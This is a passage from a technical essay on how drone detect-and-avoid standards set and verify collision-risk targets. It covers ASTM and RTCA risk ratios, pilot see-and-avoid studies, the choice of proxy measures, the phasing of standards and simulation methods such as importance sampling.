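| Has only a transponder, or neither | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The 2020 edition had the same four ratios but put aircraft with only a transponder in the stricter row, so the 2023 edition relaxed the requirement for those aircraft.

ASTM took the ratios from work by a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, and applied them to a smaller well-clear boundary of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. It justified the smaller boundary by citing the drones' lower closing speeds and the smaller chance that an NMAC with a small aircraft becomes a collision. A ratio of 0.40 under F3442 therefore does not represent the same performance as 0.40 with a 4,000-foot boundary. The definition of an NMAC also varies between standards. According to Riedel, the European standard ED-271 follows ICAO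 in using a vertical limit of 150 feet, whereas ASTM uses 100, so two aircraft that pass directly over one another with 120 feet between them have an NMAC under ED-271 but not under ASTM's standard.

The F3442 ratios account for ordinary delays, sensor limits and expected pilot performance. They leave out failures such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link or a pilot who doesn't respond, for which ASTM sets separate limits. The system must lose its function less than once per 100 flight hours in low-risk airspace and less than once per 1,000 in medium-risk airspace. If each loss lasted an hour, a system in low-risk airspace could be unavailable 1 percent of the time, which would raise a risk ratio of 0.18 to about 0.19. A fault that gives dangerously misleading information without warning could do more damage. ASTM allows fewer than one such fault per 1,000 hours in low-risk airspace and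 one per 10,000 in medium-risk airspace, ten times as many as in the 2020 edition.

ASTM warns that the ratio stops being useful in very empty airspace. If there are hardly any encounters without the system, the denominator is close to zero, and it makes more sense to check that the drone stays inside its permitted area.

A manufacturer would normally demonstrate the ratios by simulating a large set of encounters that represent the intended airspace. Riedel describes an alternative based on example simulations in F3442, which show how well a sensor must perform for the whole system to meet the ratios. A sensor that meets those requirements can count as compliant without new encounter simulations. This saves work but adds another proxy, because sensor performance stands in for the risk ratio, which already stands in for collisions. A drone that turns more slowly than the one in the example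 simulations could have a compliant sensor and still miss the ratios.

A relative target limits the actual number of collisions only when it comes with an encounter rate. The next edition of ASTM's standard, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), includes an expected rate in its scope of no more than one encounter with light crewed aircraft every four days on average. An operator who flies somewhere busier can meet every required ratio and still have more collisions than the committee anticipated. The 2025 edition also defines a measure for collisions between two drones, in line with RTCA's standard for smaller drones. Riedel reports that the RTCA standard uses a miss distance of 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. With the usual 500-foot threshold, most near misses between small drones would be harmless.

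ASTM may soon change the ratios themselves. Its *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), a work item begun in July 2025, calls for a review of recent research and an update to the performance requirements if the research justifies it. It also calls for guidance on complying with new "probabilistic" definitions of loss of well clear and of "MACproxy", the stand-in for a mid-air collision. The word "probabilistic" suggests a boundary based on the chance of a collision, which would make sense because that chance varies so much with the size of the aircraft. The change would also create a difficulty that the work item acknowledges, which is that reviewers will need some way to compare incident logs if operators use different proxies in them.

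### How well human pilots do

F3442's ratios compare a drone with one that never reacts, but aviation rules require the drone to replace a pilot who does. ASTM plans to review research on how well pilots actually see and avoid each other, including *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) from ASSURE, an FAA-funded alliance of universities. That report is still awaiting the FAA's review.

The researchers put eye-tracking glasses on student pilots, sent other aircraft past them and recorded when the students saw each one. The students did not learn the study's true purpose until afterwards. They spotted a light aeroplane in 55 of 60 encounters in which one aircraft overtook the other. They saw a helicopter in 33 of 79 encounters, including only six of the 24 that were head-on. They saw a drone with an 18-foot wingspan in 22 of 50.

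ASSURE used data from these flights and earlier ones to fit a model of how quickly a pilot notices another aircraft, then used the model to simulate encounters. The results below are for two Cessna light aircraft, at the level of pilot attentiveness that ASSURE recommends. A standard turn is 3 degrees per second.

| Pilots' reaction after a sighting | NMAC risk ratio, one pilot avoids | NMAC risk ratio, both avoid | Loss-of-well-clear ratio, both avoid |
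|---|---|---|---|
| Standard turn after 12 seconds | 0.775 | 0.584 | 0.650 |
| Standard turn after 3 seconds | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.596 |
| Turn three times as fast after 3 seconds | 0.503 | 0.247 | 0.396 |

If each pilot had an independent chance of preventing the NMAC, the ratio for two pilots would be the square of the ratio for one. In the standard case that gives 0.60, close to the simulated 0.584. ASSURE argues that a small drone must match two pilots together, because the pilot of the other aircraft usually can't see it and so can't help.

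Most of ASSURE's detailed results are above ASTM's limits of 0.3 for NMACs and 0.5 for losses of well clear, although its summary describes the ratios as in line with them. Of the 48 combinations of aircraft, turn rate and delay that ASSURE lists at the recommended attentiveness, only three meet both limits when both pilots avoid, and none do when one pilot avoids. A drone that only just met ASTM's 0.30 would have about half as many NMACs as two pilots in the standard case. If the simulations are right, a drone has to do better than pilots to meet ASTM's limit, although the limit leaves out equipment failures.

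The simulated ratios may be less precise than they look. ASSURE says they come from 10,000 encounters, but every NMAC ratio for the Cessna is a rounded multiple of 1/320. ASSURE's smaller set would give that pattern, because it has 100 encounters, each run ten times, and 32 of the 100 become NMACs if nobody reacts. Ratios from 32 different NMACs are a weak basis for choosing between, say, 0.30 and 0.35.

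### What makes a good proxy

A good proxy happens before the harm, so that people can act on it in time. It rises and falls with the harm when somebody changes the system, and it is hard to improve without making the system safer. These tests apply to any proxy, whether it is the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns on aircraft or the rate at which an AI agent attempts something forbidden.

A proxy can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse, as happened in a trial of heart drugs. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The investigators selected patients whose irregular beats were suppressed by a drug, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average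 of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Echt et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1991).

Irregular beats predicted deaths among untreated patients. But that link came from observing patients, and it no longer held once doctors intervened. The drugs reduced these beats, which were the proxy, in the patients the investigators had selected, but the death rate was 2.4 times as high as on placebo. Most of the additional deaths were from the disturbed heart rhythms the drugs were supposed to prevent.

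The NMAC is a good proxy in its timing, because two ordinary aircraft can't collide without having one first. But it doesn't cover other accidents that a DAA system could cause, such as a drone hitting a mast after turning away from traffic.

It is harder to be sure that collisions fall in proportion to NMACs. Suppose that 100 NMACs would normally include ten collisions. A system prevents the 90 that are easiest to avoid, in most of which the aircraft would have passed several hundred feet apart, and leaves ten NMACs, five of which are collisions. The NMAC risk ratio is 0.1, but the system has prevented only half of the collisions, because the probability of a collision given an NMAC has risen from 0.1 to 0.5. An analyst who kept using the old probability in the product formula would underestimate the collision rate by a factor of five.

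A developer can also improve the risk ratio without making flying safer, for example by testing on easy encounters. ASTM therefore requires encounter sets that represent the intended airspace and satisfy the aviation authority. A developer can also make the system warn about almost everything. If the simulated pilot obeys every warning, extra warnings can only help. But Riedel notes that real pilots start to ignore warnings when they receive too many, and unnecessary manoeuvres can create new conflicts with other traffic. Serres and colleagues therefore also compare the number of alerts with the number of NMACs that would have happened without the system.

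CAST exposed a bad proxy with about 1,500 patients because death was common enough to count (3.5 percent of the placebo group died). A comparable trial for a collision rate of one in 10 million hours would need about 30 million flight hours, so evidence for the link between NMACs and collisions has to come from geometry, recorded traffic and simulation.

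## Dividing a standard into phases by operating conditions and equipment

A detect and avoid (DAA) system's risk ratio depends on which aircraft a drone meets and how far away its sensors can detect them. A DAA standard therefore has to state both the airspace and the permitted equipment. RTCA's Special Committee 228 (SC-228) has divided this work into three phases. Its standard is numbered DO-365, with a letter added for each revision.

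### Phase One: crossing the lower airspace

Regulators divide airspace into classes according to who may fly there and how much air traffic controllers do to keep aircraft apart. Under instrument flight rules, a pilot follows a route that a controller has cleared. Under visual flight rules, the pilot looks out for other aircraft and often has no contact with a controller. In outline, the American classes are as follows.

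| Class | Where it is | Traffic a drone may meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18,000 to 60,000 feet | Only aircraft under instrument flight rules, which controllers keep apart |
| B | Around the busiest airports | Aircraft with transponders, which controllers keep apart |
| C | Around medium-sized airports | Aircraft with transponders and in radio contact |
| D | Around smaller airports with a control tower | Aircraft in radio contact, some without transponders |
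| E | Most other controlled airspace | A mixture, including light aircraft with neither radio contact nor a transponder |
| G | Uncontrolled airspace, mostly near the ground | Anyone, with no controller to keep them apart |

The Phase One standard, which RTCA published in May 2017, covered drones passing through Classes D, E and G, above 500 feet, on their way to or from Class A or special use airspace. Governments set special use airspace aside for activities such as military training. A drone inside Class A or special use airspace would probably not need a DAA system, according to RTCA's *Operational Services and Environment Definition (OSED) for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022).

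The drone therefore relied on the system mainly while climbing and descending. At 1,500 feet a minute, the climb from 500 to 18,000 feet takes about 12 minutes. On a 20-hour flight, the climb and descent together would take about 2 percent of the time.

Classes D, E and G are difficult airspace because they contain aircraft that don't transmit their position. But large drones had to cross them to reach Class A, so the committee started there and kept the crossing short. In Europe, EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standard for Detect and Avoid (Traffic)* (2022) began with Classes A to C, where controllers keep a drone under instrument flight rules apart from all other traffic. This made avoiding traffic easier for the equipment, but a drone bound for a small airfield would have had to leave the airspace covered by the standard to land.

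### Phases Two and Three

RTCA's *Detect and Avoid (DAA) White Paper Phase 2* (2017) set out SC-228's plans for the second phase four months after the committee published the first. Drones would be able to stay in Classes D, E and G instead of only passing through, and to fly approaches and departures at airports outside Class B. They could only pass through Class B.

Spending longer in an airspace increases the risk of each flight even if the system works equally well. Suppose one drone inspects pipelines in Class E for ten hours and another climbs through it in 12 minutes. At the same encounter rate and risk ratio, both would have the same collision rate per hour, but the first would have about 50 times as many collisions per flight.

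| Phase | Conditions | Equipment | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (2017) | Passing through Classes D, E and G | Transponder interrogation, ADS-B and air-to-air radar | Long flights in those classes, approaches to airports, small drones near the ground |
| Two (2020 to 2022) | Long flights in Classes D, E and G; approaches and departures in C, D, E and G; passing through B | Adds ground-based sensors, cameras and lighter radar | Taxiing, the visual traffic pattern, small drones near the ground |
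| Three (in progress) | Smaller drones, air taxis, cargo flights, high-altitude aircraft and taxiing | Adds a collision-avoidance system suited to air taxis | Class E above 60,000 feet |

Phase Three is organized more by type of aircraft and flight than by class of airspace. RTCA expects that small drones flying near hills and buildings will need restricted guidance, because a system that tracks only traffic might tell them to descend into the ground. Air taxis manoeuvre and land differently from the aircraft in Phase Two. The existing functions should be enough for cargo flights, but the committee did not study these flights in detail during Phase Two. High-altitude aircraft that stay up for long periods will use the system only while climbing and descending, and a separate system will keep them apart above Class A airspace.

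The order of work within Phase Three depends partly on who is willing to do it. The committee's terms allow it to prioritise according to the community's needs and support. RTCA's *Summary of Plenary #46* (2025) reports that a member proposed a standard for another kind of radio equipment in August 2025, but the committee was already struggling to find people to write the documents on its list.

Reliable Robotics is developing remotely piloted cargo aircraft, and one of its vice presidents co-chairs SC-228. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reports that the company also carried out flight tests for the FAA around an airport in California and gave the data to the committee. A use with a company behind it is therefore likely to get a standard sooner than one without, though the company's involvement doesn't make the data wrong.

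### How the sensors limit the conditions

In Phase One, a drone could find other aircraft by querying their transponders, receiving their ADS-B broadcasts or using radar. Radar is the hardest of the three to fit on a small drone. Phase One equipment could weigh 200 pounds or more, and RTCA reduced that to 50 pounds in the March 2020 revision. The revision also added a class with all its sensors on the ground. A drone without its own sensors can be much smaller, but it has to stay within range of the ground sensors.

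Engineers derive a separate standard for each type of sensor by working backwards from the DAA requirements. They calculate how early the pilot needs a warning to stay "well clear", then how far away the sensor must report the other aircraft to give that warning. This distance is called the declaration range. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Electro-Optical/Infrared (EO/IR) Sensor Systems* (2021), which covers cameras, includes simulations that derive the range for different kinds of aircraft and angles of approach.

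For radar, the range depends on how fast the drone flies, how quickly it turns and how long it takes to react. The FAA's 2025 draft order lists several radar classes on this basis. For the three classes below, it allows 25 seconds between the last radar measurement and the start of the turn. The last two columns are calculated from the order's figures, assuming the drone is at its top speed and heading straight towards an aircraft flying at 170 knots.

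| Radar class | Drone's speed (knots) | Turn rate (degrees per second) | Time to turn 90 degrees | Distance closed before the turn starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 to 291 | 1.5 | 60 seconds | 3.2 nautical miles |
| A2 | 40 to 200 | 3 | 30 seconds | 2.6 nautical miles |
| A3 | 40 to 110 | 7 | 13 seconds | 1.9 nautical miles |

The radar must detect traffic farther away than the distances in the last column, because the two aircraft keep closing while the drone turns. A radar signal travels out and back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, and halving the range cuts the power needed to a sixteenth if nothing else changes. The A3 radar is intended for aircraft with little room or power to spare, and the 110-knot speed limit helps make it practical. The same radar on a 200-knot drone could report traffic too late.

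A quicker reaction has a similar effect. The B2 class normally allows only 10 seconds before the turn, during which a 200-knot drone and the same oncoming aircraft would close by 1.0 nautical mile instead of 2.6. The manufacturer can set the speed, turn rate and delay to suit a particular aircraft, but must justify the delay.

### Equipment classes

DO-365 groups the permitted combinations into equipment classes, numbered 1 to 8 in the 2022 OSED. Riedel explains that a Class 1 system helps the pilot stay well clear but has no collision-avoidance function. Class 2 works with TCAS II, which issues climb or descend instructions to airliner crews when a collision is close. Class 3 works with ACAS Xu, a newer system designed for uncrewed aircraft. Class 5 covers approaches and departures, where the Phase 1 definition of "well clear" had caused frequent alerts in Rorie and colleagues' experiment.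 In Class 6, ground sensors send their tracks to a processor on the aircraft. Reliable Robotics' *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* describes testing this arrangement on a Cessna 208B.

Classes allow the committee to add equipment without rewriting the whole standard. For example, the only change in the March 2025 amendment was to allow Class 3 systems to use the B2 radar, and the committee timed it to be ready for the FAA's next order. However, a buyer can learn little from a manufacturer's claim to meet DO-365C without knowing the class number. A Class 1 system can fully meet the standard and still be unsuitable for landing at an airport.

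The FAA may also adopt a class long after RTCA defines the conditions it serves. RTCA added airport approaches in March 2020. The FAA's order covering Class 5 took effect in February 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*.

### When a function gets its own document

SC-228 puts major new functions into new documents and smaller additions into DO-365. ACAS Xu, for example, has its own standard, probably because DO-365 is meant to leave the choice of algorithm open. According to a standard listed by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, DO-365 sets requirements for staying well clear without prescribing an algorithm. ACAS Xu is a particular design that merges the last warning to stay well clear with the instruction to avoid a collision. DO-365 only needs an equipment class that refers to ACAS Xu.

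SC-228 is following the same plan for ACAS Xr, a version that will support air taxis. Another RTCA committee is developing the ACAS Xr standard jointly with EUROCAE, which released a draft for comment in March 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-354*). SC-228 will add a class for ACAS Xr in the next revision, DO-365D.

Taxiing needs a new document because the existing standard offers little to build on. A drone on the ground has to detect vehicles and construction barriers as well as aircraft. SC-228 is therefore starting with a system-level standard, or MASPS, that sets out the uses and functions before detailed equipment requirements are written.

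Descriptions of the operations used to be in an appendix to DO-365. In September 2022, SC-228 moved them into a separate document, DO-398, so that it could add new kinds of operation before the equipment standards for them were ready (RTCA, *SC-228 Advances Four Documents to PMC, Ready for Additional Challenges*, 2022). Fifteen months later, it revised DO-398 without having to reissue the 840-page DO-365C.

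Writing the assumptions down also lets engineers check whether their evidence matches them. In 2025, MIT Lincoln Laboratory was updating its airport encounter model, a statistical model that generates realistic encounters between aircraft for simulation. The laboratory found that much of the recorded traffic behind the model came from operations the OSED assumed were out of scope. It removed airports with parallel runways less than 4,300 feet apart and asked the committee to agree. The model now fits the stated conditions better, but simulations with it are weaker evidence for flights at the excluded airports.

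RTCA does not appear to have published DO-365D yet. The FAA's June 2026 status report still listed it as in work, and in July RTCA's *Documents Under Review* showed no SC-228 document open for final comment. The projected date has moved several times. An FAA report from September 2024 gave 31 December 2024. At its August 2025 meeting, the committee was aiming for March 2026, and its current terms give December 2026. Another delay would not be unusual, since RTCA published only 18 of the 27 documents it expected to publish in 2025, according to its *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026).

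The FAA's plans have changed too. In 2024 it had no plan to update its DAA order for DO-365D, but by June 2026 it intended to use DO-365D in the order's next version, TSO-C211b. That spring it also moved the estimated date of its DAA advisory circular from June 2027 to June 2028, more than two years after the current order took effect.

### The objections to the first edition

Members of SC-228 had concerns about the first edition beyond the missing safety analysis and top-level requirement. Some questioned whether a Class 1 system, which has no collision-avoidance function, was adequate for the flights in scope. If the drone was no longer well clear of another aircraft, the system would help the pilot restore the separation, but some members doubted that this could replace a last-moment instruction to avoid a collision. Others questioned how the system compared with a human pilot's eyes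 and whether the definition of "well clear" was usable. RTCA still recorded all of these concerns in DO-365C, five years later.

AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and pilots who would share the airspace with these drones, was more positive. Its July 2017 letter on the FAA's draft orders for DAA and radar, *Draft TSO-C211, Detect and Avoid Systems* (2017), called the standards appropriate and urged the FAA to adopt them. The letter shows that an affected group accepted the standard, but it gives no risk calculation and so doesn't answer the objection about missing analysis.

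The FAA responded by setting up an internal safety risk management panel to work out the conditions in which Class 1 or Class 2 equipment would be sufficient. The FAA then used the panel's analysis to decide what equipment a drone must carry and what other precautions its operator must take. The committee had planned to make any necessary changes to the standard in Phase Two, and it expects the FAA to update the analysis as equipment and airspace change.

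This was a reasonable way to deal with the doubts about Class 1, because a regulator can restrict where a drone flies even after the equipment standard is in print. But the panel's task covered only part of the objection. Deciding that a class is sufficient requires some idea of acceptable risk, and if the regulator doesn't publish that idea, the committee still can't trace its alert times and sensor ranges to a stated target.

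Fixing a problem in a later phase may not fix equipment already approved. Unmanned Airspace reports that manufacturers can keep making DAA equipment that the FAA approved under the earlier order. This may affect few products so far. In August 2025, eight years after the first edition, General Atomics, which makes large drones, was still applying for approval under the original orders.

### Automated lane keeping on motorways

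Road regulators also started with narrow conditions. UN Regulation 157, which the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted in June 2020, covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate within a lane while the driver does something else. The first edition limited them to 60 km/h and to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier separating opposing traffic, which in practice meant slow traffic on motorways.

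An amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, but kept the restriction on which roads the system may be used on. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 130 metres from 130 km/h. The regulation therefore ties the permitted speed to the range of the sensors. The manufacturer must show that the car can detect what is at least 46 metres ahead for 60 km/h, rising to 150 metres for 130 km/h.

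For approval at 60 km/h, the manufacturer had to submit a safety analysis for audit and pass track and road tests. These included another car cutting in from the next lane. The system had to avoid a collision if the time left before impact was more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes act. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the system must cope with anything over about 1.2 seconds. A shorter gap counts as a collision that the system may be unable to prevent.

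The 2022 extension required evidence of the longer detection range and, for lane changes, tests of how the car deals with traffic in the lane it is entering. It did not require a record of safe driving from the first phase. There was little driving to record, because Mercedes-Benz had started selling the first car approved under the regulation in Germany only the month before the vote. The case for higher speeds had to come mostly from engineering analysis and tests.

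A manufacturer can choose a maximum speed below the 130 km/h limit. When Mercedes-Benz raised the maximum speed of its system in Germany, it obtained approval for 95 km/h.

The UN's newer draft regulation on automated driving systems, prepared for a vote in 2026, has the manufacturer describe the conditions its system is designed for, such as roads, weather and speeds, instead of prescribing a type of road or a top speed. The system must recognise when it is about to leave those conditions and respond safely. The manufacturer must support the description with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Assessors also audit how the company manages safety, test the vehicle and review reports from its use on the road.

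Under this approach, a robotaxi company could begin on a few dry, well-mapped streets and later add rain or motorways, submitting new evidence each time, without waiting for the UN to write another amendment. It also makes the assessors' job harder. Under Regulation 157, they could compare two cars on the same kind of road against the same speed and detection limits, but under the newer rules each company may propose different conditions and a different argument for them.

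## Verifying a phase by simulation and test sets

After choosing a phase's conditions and equipment, a committee must find out how safe the equipment is in those conditions, even when it only just meets the standard. For Phase Two of the DAA standard, much of the safety evidence came from simulation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. To calculate the risk ratios, Serres and colleagues simulated at least a million encounters for each combination of aircraft, sensors and airspace.

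In every run, a program draws two flight paths that bring a drone and another aircraft close together. Sensor models add errors to the other aircraft's position, and tracking software combines the readings into a single estimate. DAIDALUS, NASA's reference algorithm for DAA, works out whether to alert the pilot and which headings and altitudes are safe. After a delay, a simulated pilot picks a manoeuvre and the drone flies it. The other aircraft never reacts to the drone.

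### Where the encounters come from

The flight paths come from three encounter models, which the laboratory built from recorded traffic.

| Encounters | What they represent | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Both aircraft have transponders, and a controller has probably already acted to separate them | 120 seconds |
| Uncorrelated | At least one aircraft has no transponder, and no controller has intervened | 240 seconds |
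| Terminal | The drone is taking off or landing, within 8 nautical miles of an airport | About 100 seconds |

Half of the terminal encounters come from airport radar records and half from ADS-B broadcasts that a network of volunteers collects.

The team chose the drones' speeds and climb rates itself. For example, it wanted the medium-sized drone to fly at 100 to 150 knots in half of its correlated encounters between 3,000 and 5,000 feet. It generated ten million correlated encounters for each drone and looked for a million that matched such shares. Some combinations were too rare, so the team filled about 40 percent of each set at random from the remaining encounters. MITRE, the research organisation preparing the safety assessment for the FAA, reviewed and accepted the resulting mix.

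The choice of encounters can affect the result more than the choice of equipment. With the same radar and 2,200-foot "well clear" boundary, the medium drone had a risk ratio of 0.20 in uncorrelated encounters and 0.58 in correlated ones. Serres and colleagues think aircraft in the correlated set close too fast for such a small boundary, so the alert comes too late.

### Importance sampling

Most aircraft that come near each other pass safely. If the program drew encounters as often as they really happen, it would spend nearly all its time on harmless ones. Importance sampling draws the dangerous ones more often and then reduces their weight in the result:

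estimated probability = (1/N) × Σ wᵢfᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is the probability p of run i's encounter in real traffic, divided by the probability q that the program draws it. If the program draws an encounter a thousand times as often as it occurs in real traffic, each run with that encounter has a weight of 1/1000.

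Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and an analyst wants a standard error of 10 percent of that rate. In a plain simulation, the relative error is about 1/√(Np), where p is now the failure rate, so the analyst needs about 100 failures, or 100 million runs. Suppose instead that the program draws encounters so that 10 percent of runs fail, and each failure has a weight of 1/100,000. The estimate is still 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million, but the relative error is √(0.9/(0.1N)), which reaches 10 percent after 900 runs.

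Real weights are less even, and a few runs with large weights can dominate the result. That probably explains why a million correlated encounters gave fairly imprecise estimates. For the medium drone with radar and a transponder sensor, the risk ratio was 0.16, with a 95 percent interval of 0.13 to 0.22. NMACs were already common in the terminal encounters, so their frequency didn't need to be boosted. For the same drone in those encounters, with ground sensors instead of radar, the interval was only 0.088 to 0.091.

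Serres and colleagues calculated these intervals by bootstrapping. In outline, the analyst randomly draws a new set of runs from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. After doing this 100 times, the analyst takes the range that contains about 95 of the ratios.

This measures random variation between samples, but it can't account for a kind of failure that never appeared in the runs. Suppose the system in the example also fails in a way nobody thought of, once in every two million real encounters, and the program draws such cases only once in 100,000 runs. The true failure rate is then 1.5 in a million. A test of 900 runs will include none of these cases about 99 times in 100, and the estimate will then stay near one in a million, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. Bootstrapping can't widen that interval because it reuses only the runs that took place. If one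 such case appeared, its weight would be 0.05, and the estimate would jump to about 57 in a million. More runs won't help if the program can't generate such cases at all.

### Modelling equipment that only just complies

The team mostly set the sensor models to the worst performance the standard allows. The simulated radar, for example, has a typical error of one degree in each direction. At 4 nautical miles, that error is more than 400 feet, so the radar can show another aircraft above the drone when it is below, or the reverse.

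Some settings were more favorable. The radar always detected an aircraft within its range and field of view, and the ground sensors never lost track of one. The team also left out equipment failures, which MITRE was to cover separately. This omission matters because Allen, Arnold and colleagues (2016), in *UAS Surveillance Criticality*, reported signs of significant ADS-B loss in equipment already in service.

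The simulated pilot takes 8 seconds on average to start manoeuvring after a first warning, or 5 seconds near an airport, where pilots responded faster in NASA's experiments. The pilot sometimes turns less than the system suggests, or in the other direction, as people did in experiments. Before the pilot sees anything, the sensors, computers and radio link add a delay of 3 to 5 seconds, depending on the equipment class. The pilot's command then takes another second to reach the drone.

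### The final risk ratios

The team simulated three drones, each with the top speed of one of the radar classes A1 to A3. The large one (A1) climbs at 2,500 feet a minute, the medium one (A2) at 1,500 and the slow one (A3) at 500. Class 8 in the table relies on ground sensors to find aircraft that don't transmit their position.

| Equipment classes and sensors | Encounters | Large drone | Medium drone | Slow drone |
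|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6: radar, transponder | Correlated | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 6: the same, plus TCAS II | Correlated | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 8: ground sensors, ADS-B | Correlated | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 6: radar only | Uncorrelated | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 6: ground sensors only | Uncorrelated | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 1, 5 and 6: ground sensors, transponder | Terminal | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
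| 5 and 8: ground sensors, ADS-B | Terminal | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The slow drone has the highest ratio in every row. It turns faster than the others, but it climbs slowly and can't easily get out of the way of faster traffic.

Serres and colleagues warn that many configurations "may not meet required risk ratios" even with the most accurate sensors, but don't give those ratios. The figures were inputs to MITRE's analysis, so the simulation alone can't determine whether Phase Two is safe enough. As a rough comparison, ASTM's limits for smaller drones are 0.18 and 0.30. The large and medium drones are below 0.30 in every row, but the slow drone exceeds that limit in four of the seven.

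### Near misses that the system causes

Serres and colleagues call the NMACs that the system fails to prevent "unresolved" and those it causes "induced". The results for the medium drone in correlated encounters show why the distinction is useful.

| Sensors | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and transponder, altitude in 100-foot steps | 0.067 | 0.091 | 0.158 |
| The same, plus ADS-B | 0.030 | 0.313 | 0.343 |
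| All three, altitude in 25-foot steps | 0.026 | 0.107 | 0.132 |

Adding ADS-B more than halved the unresolved risk but more than tripled the induced risk. When the tracking software switched between sensors, its estimates jumped, especially its estimate of the other aircraft's rate of climb or descent. The drone could then manoeuvre to avoid a climb or descent that wasn't happening. The loss-of-well-clear ratio still improved from 0.65 to 0.58, so anyone who looked only at that ratio would have thought the extra sensor made the system safer.

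TCAS II, which can only tell an aircraft to climb or descend, caused a similar problem for the slow drone. The drone gains only about 200 feet in 25 seconds at its best climb rate. Adding TCAS II raised the induced part of the drone's ratio from 0.37 to 0.69.

A system can induce more risk than it removes. The team found that doubling the ground sensors' horizontal errors made little difference, but quadrupling their error in vertical speed raised the medium drone's ratio in correlated encounters to 2.17, of which 2.10 was induced. A drone with those sensors would have more than twice as many NMACs as one that never reacted. In the correlated set, controllers have already kept most aircraft apart, so there are few NMACs to prevent and many safe passes that a bad manoeuvre could turn into NMACs.

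The pilot can partly compensate for a sensor's weakness. With both vertical errors quadrupled, the ratio in uncorrelated encounters was 0.61 when the pilot could turn, climb or descend, and 0.38 when the pilot could only turn.

### Delays and lost links

To find out how much delay the system could tolerate, the team simulated the medium drone near airports, with ADS-B as its only sensor.

| Delay before the pilot sees the information | Risk ratio |
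|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.03 |
| 2 seconds | 0.05 |
| 4 seconds (most classes) | 0.13 |
| 5 seconds (Class 6) | 0.20 |
| 10 seconds | 0.35 |
| 15 seconds | 0.45 |

Serres and colleagues describe the ratio's increase between 4 and 5 seconds as about 60 percent, but their unrounded figures, 0.1335 and 0.2043, give 53 percent. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, so the increase is too large to be chance. Aircraft near an airport may start so close together that the drone has only a few seconds to act. In one example, the warning reached the pilot 11 seconds into the run, the closest approach came at 15 seconds, and the drone manoeuvred too late.

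The team also tested interruptions in the radio link between the pilot and the drone. RTCA's standard for the link allows interruptions of 3 seconds, and the team had to decide whether DAA could tolerate that. In Phase One, MITRE counted 695 NMACs with no interruption and 875 with a 5-second interruption, an increase of 26 percent. Because 5 seconds was considered acceptable, the team used a 25 percent increase in NMACs as a rough limit for Phase Two.

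A 3-second interruption at the first warning raised the ratio from 0.134 to 0.155, or 16 percent. The limit was 0.167, an increase of about 25 percent, so the team concluded that the 3-second requirement was acceptable. But the confidence interval extended to 0.175, so the result doesn't rule out an increase above the limit. A 5-second interruption raised the ratio by 38 percent and would have failed, although that length was accepted in Phase One for flight away from airports.

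In another way, the test was harsh, because it interrupted the link at the worst moment in every encounter. The team estimated that a 3-second interruption would affect about one terminal encounter in 30. If the other 29 are unaffected, the increase in risk averaged over all 30 is about half a percent.

Delay affects every encounter. The extra second in Class 6 would have exceeded the 25 percent limit, but the team didn't apply the limit to delay. The limit is also weak as a general rule because it is based on an increase that people had accepted before, not on a safety target. If three successive phases each allowed 25 percent more risk than the last, the risk would almost double.

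### What the simulation may get wrong

Before calculating the ratios near airports, the team excluded encounters that began with an NMAC or a loss of well clear, or that set off a warning in the first ten seconds, because the system had no time to respond. That is reasonable if the short warning comes from where the simulation happens to start. But a real aircraft can also appear late, for instance after taking off nearby.

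The team also excluded encounters in which the algorithm marked every altitude as unsafe, about 4 percent of the remaining encounters with an alert. Serres and colleagues say this isn't expected to happen in operation. This exclusion is riskier because it depends on what the system did and could remove the cases the system can't handle. Suppose 1,000 encounters produce an alert and 200 of them would become NMACs without the system. In the worst case, the 40 excluded encounters are all among those 200 and the system fails in every one. If 16 of the other 160 still become NMACs, the ratio is 0.10 with the exclusion and 0.28 without it. The team describes these exclusions for the delay and interruption tests but doesn't mention them for the final terminal runs.

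The simulated pilot is another source of uncertainty. In correlated encounters, the medium drone with radar and a transponder sensor produced about 1,870 alerts for every NMAC that would have happened without the system. The simulated pilot responds to every alert, but a real pilot may not. Real pilots can also do better than the model. In earlier NASA simulations with a similar pilot model, the simulated pilot sometimes abandoned an avoiding turn that a person would have continued.

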